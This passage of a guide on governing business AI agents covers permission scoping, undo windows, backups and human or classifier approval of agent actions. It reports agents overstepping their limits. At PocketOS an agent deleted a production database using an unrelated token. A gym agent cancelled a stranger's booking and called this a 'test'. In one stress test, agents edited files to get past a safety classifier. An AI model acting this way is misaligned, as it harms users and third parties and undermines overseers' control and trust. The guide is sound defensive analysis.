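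Splitting the permissions between two agents may not help. Suppose the first agent reads invoices and changes vendor records, and the second reads vendor records and the customer database. The first can influence the second through the vendor records, so Parisel adds the second agent's permissions to the first agent's total. The first agent again scores 0.875, although it can't open the customer database itself.

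The measure has large gaps. Two permissions on the same resource always have a distance of zero, so an agent that can both read and delete a database scores no worse than one that can only read it. Parisel acknowledges this and leaves the severity of operations to later work. In the illustration, the pair with the lowest score is also the pair a fraudster would want most, since a forged invoice could lead the agent to change a vendor's bank account. Because the measure looks for permissions that cross departments, it can miss fraud within a single department, which is common.

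Parisel hasn't tested whether high scores predict real incidents, and the company has to choose the sensitivity values and the maximum itself. The theory also treats every possible influence as full control, so it will flag some harmless arrangements. A company with a handful of agents can get much of the benefit without the formula by listing, for each agent, which other agents read its output and whose access it can approve or help to justify.

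### Choosing permissions for each task automatically

A handwritten list works for an agent that does one job. A general assistant may summarise a contract at nine and update a database at ten, and an account that covers both is too broad for either. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests whether software can choose the permissions for each task before the agent starts. The system grants a permission only if three layers agree:

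1. **A role ceiling** lists everything that a department's agents may ever have.
2. **A classifier** reads the description of the task and predicts which permissions it needs. This is a small language model that can run on the company's own machines.
3. **Prohibition rules** remove dangerous combinations. One rule takes away web requests from an agent that can also read the database, unless company policy allows that department to have both.

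Noyan used 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and used the other 100 for testing. Noyan also gave each permission one to three risk points, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points. The table shows how much of that exposure each arrangement removed and how many tasks lost a permission they needed.

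| Layers in use | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% reduction in exposure overstates the benefit because the baseline is an agent with every permission in the company. A fairer baseline is an agent that already has a role ceiling. The classifier removed 78.3% of that agent's remaining exposure, which is still a large reduction. The score also counts needed permissions as exposure, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Adding the role ceiling to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 points, but only because two tasks lost a permission they needed.

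The main obstacle to using the system is that it blocks legitimate work. Nearly one task in four would have failed or had to ask a person for more access. Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and at least 90% of granted permissions should be correct, averaged across permission types. No version met both conditions. With the same thresholds, 11% of tasks lost a needed permission when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the classifier, compared with 21% for the other model, but Haiku left nearly twice as much unneeded exposure.

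A better classifier could reduce the lost work but would hardly reduce the exposure further. With the ceiling and the classifier in place, about 4.9 of the 31 points remained on average, and only about 0.5 of those came from permissions that the task didn't need. The rest came from access that the work requires, which a manipulated agent could still misuse, as when an invoice agent pays a forged invoice.

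The main classifier never granted a forbidden pair of permissions, so the prohibition rules behind it never took effect. Noyan also tested the rules without the classifier, as if an attacker had got around it. They reduced three departments' exposure by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6%, 22% and 31% of their legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair. Noyan suggests applying the rules while the agent works, so that using one permission in a pair blocks the other, but hasn't tested this.

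Some of the errors came from permissions that were too broad. "Read the database" covered both harmless and confidential tables, and it accounted for 34% of the unneeded exposure that the classifier left in place. Noyan proposes splitting this permission by the sensitivity of the data. A company that writes its permission lists by hand can do the same, and may gain more from this than from a better way of assigning broad permissions.

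The study counted the permissions that the system withheld from legitimate tasks. It didn't run an agent or attempt an attack, so it can't show how many harmful actions the system would block. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the classifier might do worse in other departments.

Noyan's classifier treats the task description as trustworthy, so an attacker who can influence that description may gain extra permissions. This matters most for background agents. If an email starts the agent and the platform passes the email's text to the classifier, the sender helps decide what the agent may do. The company should write a fixed description for each trigger, such as "process a routine supplier invoice". The permissions are then the same on every run, so a list written by hand can replace the classifier. The classifier is more useful for assistants that receive varied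 requests from staff. A company could first run it in a mode that only records what it would have refused, to see how many of the company's tasks would have failed.

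## Limiting actions that cannot be undone

Even with carefully narrowed permissions, an agent can still do harm. An invoice agent has to be able to pay invoices, so it can also pay a wrong one. How much harm that does depends largely on whether anyone can reverse the payment, and a company can often arrange in advance for payments to be reversible.

### Restoring, compensating and neither

*Atomix* (2026), a design for controlling when an agent's actions become final, uses a travel booking as its example. If the trip falls through, the agent can release a refundable hold on the flight at no cost and cancel the hotel for a fee, but nobody can recall the confirmation email.

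Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide agents' actions into five classes along these lines. The examples here are from an accounts department:

| Class | What it takes to reverse the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Look up a purchase order |
| Restorable | Whoever is using the agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Edit an internal note that has a version history |
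| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Cancel an order for a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover | Someone else has to help, or the effort has no clear limit | Delete a database that only the hosting company can restore |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the action or make up for it | Send the vendor list to a stranger |

In this scheme, exact restoration requires that the system kept the earlier state in full, that the user already has the authority to put it back, and that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. So a log of a vendor's old bank details is not enough if a payment has already gone to the new account.

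The class also depends on the circumstances. If the agent pays an honest supplier twice, the supplier will probably refund the money. If it pays a fraudster, the money is likely to be gone once the payment settles. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation can also fail, because it is a separate operation with its own permissions. Even when it succeeds, it may not reverse every consequence. A supplier who receives a missing payment late may have already given the delivery slot to someone else.

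Waghmare and Sufi found that whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends on the browser and the type of text field. When they reopened a closed tab in Firefox or in Chromium, the browser that Chrome is built on, unsaved text in a plain text box came back. Safari lost that text, and all three browsers lost unsaved text in a richer editor. An agent that works through the screen could therefore destroy a clerk's half-written note with a click that would be harmless on a colleague's computer.

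A connector's labels are a poor guide to these classes. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a developer can mark a tool as read-only or destructive but cannot mark an action as compensable. Waghmare and Sufi published draft ratings for 536 tools. They rated 203 as changing something, and 115 of those as irreversible. The ratings depend heavily on judgement. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. A company will learn more by performing each of its agent's actions on test data and then trying to reverse it.

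### When reading becomes irreversible

Looking up a customer's record doesn't alter it, but the agent could then send the contents outside the company in an email or web request, and restoring a backup wouldn't undo that disclosure. The company can change a leaked password, but not a customer's medical history or what a competitor has learned from a leaked price list.

Waghmare and Sufi address this with a rule that takes the order of actions into account. Once the agent has read any data, every action that could send data out counts as irreversible unless the company has approved the destination. They applied the rule to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. In 29 of those runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that required approval only for changes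 would have done so in 18.

The other 11 cases all depend on treating a web page request as an action that could leak data. This wider rule raised the number of stops across 1,209 ordinary runs only slightly, from 1,895 to 1,904. However, Waghmare and Sufi only replayed old records, so nobody knows whether the people asked to approve these actions would have spotted the attacks.

### The PocketOS deletion

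PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder described the events that weekend: Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

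1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token for adding and removing web domains.
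4. It used the token to send Railway a single delete command. Railway's system asked for no confirmation, and the production data was gone in nine seconds.
5. The backups listed for the volume disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

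Railway recovered the database, although early coverage gave the impression that the data was lost for good. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, for example, describes the deletion but not the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April and describes the data as restored, "apparently in full". Railway also reports that the customer has all its data back. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for a weekend, and the recovery could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental businesses.

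Railway's version appears in a blog post by one of its staff, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the command and disagree mainly about what surrounded it:

| | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every Railway token has full access, and nothing warned him of this | This token covered the whole account. Narrower ones existed, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious |
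| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site |
| Undo | The programming interface deleted the volume at once | The same, although the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion |

Railway's account is more reliable on whether the data still existed, since Railway recovered it. But Crane had good reason to think the backups were gone, because he quotes a line in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used to recover the data.

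Both sides have a point about tokens. Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. But Abdelwahab doesn't describe any simple token limited to managing domains, so a token for the right project might still have been able to delete that project's volumes.

Crane also asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model composes such an answer afterwards, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, although headlines called it a confession. Crane's statement that the agent's instructions already contained a rule against destructive commands is more useful.

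The most avoidable part of the incident was the difference between the two ways of deleting a volume. If a person had deleted it in the dashboard, PocketOS could have restored it without help for the next 48 hours. Because the agent used the programming interface, only Railway's staff could recover it, and for days nobody knew whether they would succeed. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that deletions through the interface would now also wait 48 hours. According to Abdelwahab, the company now delays deleting backups as well.

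Abdelwahab recommends that customers connect agents through Railway's own agent connection, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent can't "go rogue" there. This connection is safer than a token in a file, but using it would not have removed the file where the PocketOS agent found a credential nobody had meant it to use.

### A television season and a gym class

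In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported a claim that an agent had erased the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. The claim came from anonymous sources cited by the newspaper Aftonbladet, who said the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to its server.

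The agent's part in this is unconfirmed. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, and Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that TV4's programme director did not entirely rule out AI involvement. The case therefore shouldn't count as evidence about agents. Nobody disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, but the team has to edit the season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to some time in 2027. At PocketOS, the agent's role was clear, but early reports of permanent loss were wrong. TV4's finished edit does seem to be gone, though it is unclear who deleted it.

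A smaller case from August 2026 affected someone who had nothing to do with the agent. A man named Andrew asked an OpenClaw agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, according to an ABC News (Australia) report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. When he asked the agent to put the person back, it replied that it couldn't.

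The other customer would have had to rejoin the queue at the end. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* found no evidence that anyone had told them why their place had disappeared. All these reports rely on the ABC story, including the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notice that used the case to warn about agents that take shortcuts.

The agent could cancel another person's place but not restore it. The gym's staff could perhaps have restored it by hand, but only if they had known about the cancellation. Business systems often have the same imbalance. For example, an account may be able to cancel a supplier's delivery slot but not rebook it once another supplier has taken it. Before giving an agent a tool that cancels or deletes, a company should check that someone on duty can reverse the action and that anyone outside the company who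 loses something would find out.

### How long an undo window has to be

Railway's 48-hour delay is a form of soft deletion, in which a system hides a record or schedules its removal and erases it only after a set period. If the programming interface had worked this way in April, Crane could probably have restored the database himself within minutes, because he noticed the deletion almost immediately.

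If a background agent deletes a set of vendor records at 18:00 on Friday and the accounts team notices at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours have passed. A 48-hour window for restoring the records would have closed at 18:00 on Sunday, 15 hours before the team noticed.

The window has to be longer than the longest time the work can go unchecked, plus the time staff need to respond. Over Easter, an office may be empty from 18:00 on Thursday until 09:00 on Tuesday, which is 111 hours. A seven-day window, or 168 hours, would cover that and leave staff 57 hours to respond. If the supplier offers only 48 hours, the company can send every deletion alert to someone who works weekends, or block the agent from deleting anything between Friday afternoon and Monday morning.

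Soft deletion also has gaps that a longer recovery window won't fix. It usually covers deleted records but not overwritten ones, so if the agent replaces a vendor's bank details, the old details may not be in the recycle bin. Recovering them requires a version history. An agent can also get around soft deletion if it can empty the recycle bin or delete data through another route with different rules, as at Railway.

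### Backups that the agent cannot reach

An isolated backup is a copy that no credential within the agent's reach can delete. It must at least be in a separate account, and a separate provider is safer. The company also has to practise restoring from it, since Mastiff's team didn't find out that its backup didn't work until it needed it. The age of the newest copy determines how much work is lost. A company with nightly backups can lose a day's records, while Crane, who had only an old copy, was missing three months of records until Railway found them.

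Restoring a backup can erase changes made after it was saved. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then simulated a later change by a colleague. Restoring the saved copy to undo the agent's edit also erased the colleague's change in all eight tests. Another method compared versions of the file to remove only the agent's edit. It succeeded in the four tests where the two changes were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both changes were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

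The restored system may also no longer match the systems connected to it. After Crane restored the old copy, some newer customers had no account in PocketOS's database, but its payment service kept billing them. An accounts department could have the same problem if it restored last week's vendor records while the bank kept this week's payments. It is safer to save the current state first and then restore only the records the agent damaged.

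### Holding actions back

A backup cannot reverse a sent email or a settled payment. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) argues that for payments, messages and disclosures, compensating for an action afterwards is a weaker protection than preventing it. Prevention here mostly means keeping the agent's work from taking effect as soon as it is done.

**Staged changes.** The agent prepares a group of changes that take effect only when a person or system releases them. Railway's dashboard works this way and lets the user inspect a list of the differences first. *Cordon* (2026) proposes the same treatment for an agent's effects on outside systems. The software holds the effects back during the task, checks them together at the end, and then releases or drops them. After release, it no longer treats them as recoverable.

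Staging fails if the agent can act without it, as the PocketOS agent could. It also doesn't suit jobs that require the agent to act partway through, such as sending a supplier a question when the agent needs the answer to continue.

**Drafts.** The simplest staged change is an unsent reply, which the agent can write and a person can delete without consequence. As with prepared payments, this protection is lost if another program sends the drafts automatically.

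**Dry runs.** Some tools can list the effects of a command without carrying it out. A dry run at PocketOS might have shown that the command would delete a production volume. But the agent can skip the dry run unless the harness requires one, and the data can change between the preview and the real command. The preview may also change data itself. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database query can begin with the keyword for reading data and still call a function that changes it. The gym agent told Andrew that it had "tested" whether it could cancel a stranger's reservation, when it had actually cancelled it.

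**Delayed payments.** The company can hold each payment the agent prepares until, say, the next working day, and let the accounts team cancel it before then. The delay should count only working hours, because a 24-hour hold on a payment prepared on Friday evening ends on Saturday evening, before anyone has looked at it.

A delay doesn't prevent duplicates, which can happen when the agent doesn't know whether a payment has gone through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by completing an agent's action on the server and then losing the confirmation. The main study used two small open models from Meta, which completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. In trials where the agent could do the task normally, it recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. With software that simply repeated any failed request, 53.3% of all trials ended with a duplicate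 effect. The rate was 60% for subscription renewals and 35% for wire transfers.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a reference number that stays the same when the software repeats a request, so that the server can recognise the repeat and ignore it. On the three services in the study that supported these keys, every agent that could do the task recovered without creating duplicates. On five of the services that didn't support them, every trial produced a duplicate even though the agent sent a key. A company should ask its bank or payment provider whether it checks these keys. If it doesn't, the agent should look up the payment's status before trying again.

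### Spending and rate caps

Caps limit the damage from a mistake but don't make any of it reversible. They work best against repeated errors, such as an agent paying the same invoice all weekend. If a €2,000 daily cap resets at midnight, an agent can still spend €8,000 between Friday evening and Monday morning, because that period touches four calendar days.

Spending caps on individual agents also add up. If an invoice agent can hand work to four others and each of the five has a €2,000 daily cap, the group can spend €10,000 in a day. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* proposes a shared budget for such groups. A payment counts against that budget while its outcome is uncertain, so money already spent doesn't become available again if the confirmation is lost.

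A rate cap would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent needed only one command to do the damage. If a single action could do serious harm, the company has to remove the permission for it or put another control in front of it.

### How often agents repair their own errors

Even a capable agent may fail to notice and correct its mistakes. Abdelwahab observes that a person who makes a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. Recent experiments mostly support him.

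In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made by themselves in three sets of simulated tasks, which covered phone and banking services, scripted series of user requests, and personal apps. They restored each situation as it stood just after the error and had up to 12 models continue from there. To count as a complete recovery, a run had to correct the error, leave other protected data intact, finish the task and, if there was a simulated customer, tell the customer about the error. The best model managed this in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% with repair instructions.

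In one group of tasks, Dokme and colleagues looked at errors they knew could be fixed. Telling the agent that something was wrong, or even where the error was, changed almost nothing. Giving it a description of what had changed and a tested way to reverse it raised the number of corrected runs from 10 to 70 out of 228, although only 37 of those were complete recoveries. A company that wants its agent to help with repairs should therefore have the repair steps written and tested before anything goes wrong.

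Finishing the task is also poor evidence that the agent has cleaned up. In the tasks with personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the normal test left the original error in place, including some that left a duplicate payment. An accounts team that checks only whether the right supplier was paid would miss a duplicate payment.

Agents do better when the software running them can restore an earlier state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files and conversation at each step, so that the agent can return to an earlier point with a note on what went wrong. On 50 software tasks where an agent had become stuck, agents that carried on from that point completed 8%, while agents that could rewind completed 30%. In a separate test, the success rate fell from 87.8% to 43.9% when the system restored only the conversation and not the files.

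These were engineering tasks with automatic checks that let the agent detect when its work was wrong. An invoice agent rarely has such checks. Zhuang and colleagues' system can also restore only files in the agent's own workspace. It can't undo a network request or anything the agent has done in an outside service, so it would not have restored PocketOS's volume. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback of any kind was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that reversing an outside effect such as a payment was rarer still.

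Some errors cannot be repaired. Of the 129 errors in *SecondChance*, Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 and proved that 15 had none, while the other 57 remained uncertain. For some errors, they also established exactly when correction became impossible. In each of these cases, that was when the mistaken action was taken, so any control that took effect afterward would have been too late.

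## Deciding which actions a person must approve

If an action can't be reversed, a person has to decide whether to allow it before the agent takes it. A company can ask a person to approve the agent's plan, each action it proposes, or the finished change before it takes effect. It can also have a person review the work after the agent finishes. The choice determines what the person can still stop and how many requests they have to answer. People who answer hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them.

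### From the plan to the review

Suppose the invoice agent is preparing Friday's payments.

| What the person looks at | What they can stop | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | A wrong approach, such as paying disputed invoices | The agent has read whatever it needed to write the plan |
| Each action | That action | The actions before it have taken effect |
| The final effect, held until release | The whole set of payments | The agent has read the records, and may have sent data elsewhere |
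| The finished work | A repeat of the same mistake | The payments have gone out |

Reviewing a plan is a good way to correct a misunderstanding, but the plan seldom names every payment because the agent hasn't opened all the invoices yet. The agent can also depart from the plan unless software outside the model enforces each step, as in Foerster and colleagues' design for screen agents. For a background agent, someone usually approves the plan once, before launch, when they can't know what later invoices will contain.

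A person who approves every action has the most chances to intervene, but has to judge each action from the request alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes the usual command, `make clean && make`. In one project this deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because a file in that project defines "clean" differently. The approver sees the same command in both cases. Likewise, "release payment batch 118" looks the same whether or not the batch includes a forged invoice.

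Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that judges commands by their effects. It runs each command in an isolated environment and gives a separate model a short report of which files the command changed, which protected files it read and where it tried to connect. The model either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. The team tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Of these tasks, 71.6% ended in harm without any approval and 7.8% with Caper.

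Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. Caper blocked 1.0% of these, while the same model without the report blocked 61.8%, so making an approver stricter is a poor substitute for showing it the command's effect. The same team designed Caper and the test, which included no attacker who knew about Caper and tried to deceive it. The approver was a model, not a person, although a person who sees only the command lacks the same information.

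A company can't make a payment as a trial. Caper has the same limitation, so Wu and colleagues cut off the network during the trial run. The closest equivalent to a trial run for payments is a staged batch that shows every payee, amount and account before release.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards can't prevent the first loss. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. Of the tasks with hidden harm, 35.3% still ended badly. On a second set of 682 tasks, some of which involved leaks, the rate was 21.2%, compared with 19.7% without any approval. That difference could be due to chance or to the different software around the agents, but undoing file changes can't reverse a leak. The agent was checking its own work, so the test doesn't show how well a person would do.

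Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is enough when the work has no effect until somebody accepts it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed software changes waiting for him in the morning. When the agent comments on a colleague's work in his name, he reads each comment before it goes out. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their practices illustrate a sensible division of labour but may not be common.

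### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one action in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with the 39% of plans that users reject, and concludes that people look at plans more closely. That is probably true, but people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

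Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are so broad that Anthropic considers them equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. A company that asks its staff for too many approvals may therefore get fewer than if it had asked for only a handful.

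### Anthropic's test of people and a classifier

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by letting a model make most of the decisions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services, go to an action classifier, a separate model that blocks those it judges dangerous. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the agent's explanations or the content its tools return. Anthropic withholds these so that neither the agent's explanations nor an injected instruction can lead the classifier to a bad decision.

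The August post compares this classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run either way.

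The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, and 110 got past both. Having a person answer every prompt in addition to using the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people over time, but the drop is consistent with fatigue.

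Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in the announcement that made it the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful than an employee would, since deleting a file in a test environment does them no harm. Anthropic's post doesn't describe their programming experience or report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it. But the study measured people clicking through routine prompts, so it can't show how well an accountant would check three large payments a day.

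Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and a model graded the severity of any harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the manual group may have included people doing riskier work.

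The same post reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, in a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation. The result is also weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with auto mode off.

### The independent stress test

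In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 and found that it let through 81% of unsafe actions. They gave 128 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, asking it to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they could match, and how much damage a mistake could do. The tests ran in isolated environments with simulated systems.

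For each request, the team had an exact list of what the agent was allowed to change. The items it had to leave alone often had similar names. A user might want to cancel `job-dev-4812-a`, for example, while `job-dev-4812-s` had to keep running. An action counted as unsafe if it affected anything that wasn't on the list. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
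|---|---|---|
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Actions the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits, which it doesn't check | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

Auto mode exempts edits to project files because programmers can inspect and reverse them later. In the test, some of those files held the list of jobs or stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it edited the list instead, which had the same effect as the command and needed no approval. An office agent could do something similar by changing a spreadsheet that another program uses to make payments.

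Deleting stored files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without those tasks, the miss rate would be 37 out of 58, or 64%, so the overall miss rate depends on the mix of tasks but would be high with any of the mixes available here. Auto mode also did little to raise the share of tasks the agent finished safely, which was 29.7% with permission checks switched off and 32.8% with auto mode on.

The study used Claude Opus to label unsafe actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues calculate that changing the other six would barely alter the result. The study had no human approvers, though, so it doesn't show that people would have done better. A person asked to approve the cancellation of `job-dev-4812-s` might easily have missed the last letter.

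### Why the results differ so much

Several tests have measured how often the classifier misses a dangerous action, with very different results:

| Test | What counted as dangerous | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real cases | Actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later | 17% |
| Anthropic, 1,053 planted commands | One clearly dangerous command per session | 11% |
| Apollo Research for Anthropic, after improvements | Synthetic attacks designed to get past the classifier | 7% |
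| Ji and colleagues, 142 actions | Any change to something outside the user's request | 81% |

The definition of "dangerous" probably explains most of the difference. Erasing a disk is dangerous whoever orders it, but cancelling a job is routine and does harm only if the job belongs to somebody else. An approver therefore has to know who owns the job, and the classifier has no access to the tool output that would show this. Anthropic found a related weakness in its own 52 cases. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to.

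The tasks also differed. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, while Anthropic's 52 cases came from its employees' ordinary work. With so few cases, the true miss rate for that kind of work could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%.

Anthropic also changed the classifier after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it. The newer version gets more information about the project it protects, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's August post doesn't report a rerun of the April stress test, so it's unclear whether the newer version does better on those tasks.

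The classifier's settings also affect how many cases it misses and how many ordinary actions it blocks. Its first stage, a quick check, missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A second, slower stage, which reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. A company that prefers more interruptions and fewer misses can't assume that a supplier made the same choice.

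Wu and colleagues ran a more recent outside test of auto mode. Harm occurred in 14.8% of their 682 tasks with auto mode, compared with 19.7% without approval. On the tasks with hidden harm, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so they tested the design of auto mode more than the product Anthropic sells. The modest improvement supports the idea that any approver, human or not, has trouble catching harm that the request doesn't reveal.

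### Ten harmful actions in a thousand

Imagine an agent that takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. If the published rates applied, the results would be:

| Who decides, and where the rate comes from | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| People in Anthropic's study (13.6%) | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| The classifier in Anthropic's study (89%) | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| The classifier in the stress test (19%) | 1.9 | 8.1 |

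The classifier would also block about four of the 990 harmless actions at the 0.4% rate from Anthropic's earlier post, or 196 at the stress test's 19.8%. At the higher rate, staff would soon want to switch it off. The table also gives every harmful action equal weight. If the one action that gets through in the second row is a €50,000 payment to a fraudster, that loss would outweigh the benefit of catching nine wrongly addressed reminders.

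These rates don't transfer directly to invoices or customer records because they all come from coding agents, and at least in Anthropic's study, the danger was often visible in the command. A fraudulent payment request looks just like an honest one until it is checked against records, which may show that the bank account has changed since last month or that no purchase order exists. A classifier that can't see those records can't detect the fraud. An accounts clerk who recognises the supplier may do far better than 13.6%, or may do no better after reviewing fifty invoices.

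Background agents raise a further problem because auto mode compares each action with what the user has asked for. When an incoming email starts the invoice agent, no user has asked for anything that day, so the classifier can check actions only against the agent's standing instructions. This will matter more as such classifiers spread beyond programming. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans, but the data in its post covers only Claude Code. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

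A company can get its own figures by using Anthropic's method. The approval screen occasionally shows a request with a known fault, such as a payment to the wrong account, and approving it has no effect. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when. Twenty tests are enough to expose a serious problem but not to rule one out, because approvers who catch all 20 could still be missing up to about 14% of such faults.

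### Three tiers of approval

Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, proposes a way to decide which actions need a person. The paper describes an architecture for giving agents access to company knowledge, and it sorts their actions into three tiers, plus a class of actions that an agent may not even request. The last column applies the scheme to the invoice agent:

| Tier | Who decides | Mouzouni's examples | Invoice agent |
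|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The agent | Read documents, write drafts | Match an invoice to its purchase order |
| Soft approval | The user confirms in the agent's own window | Send an internal message | Ask a colleague about a missing delivery note |
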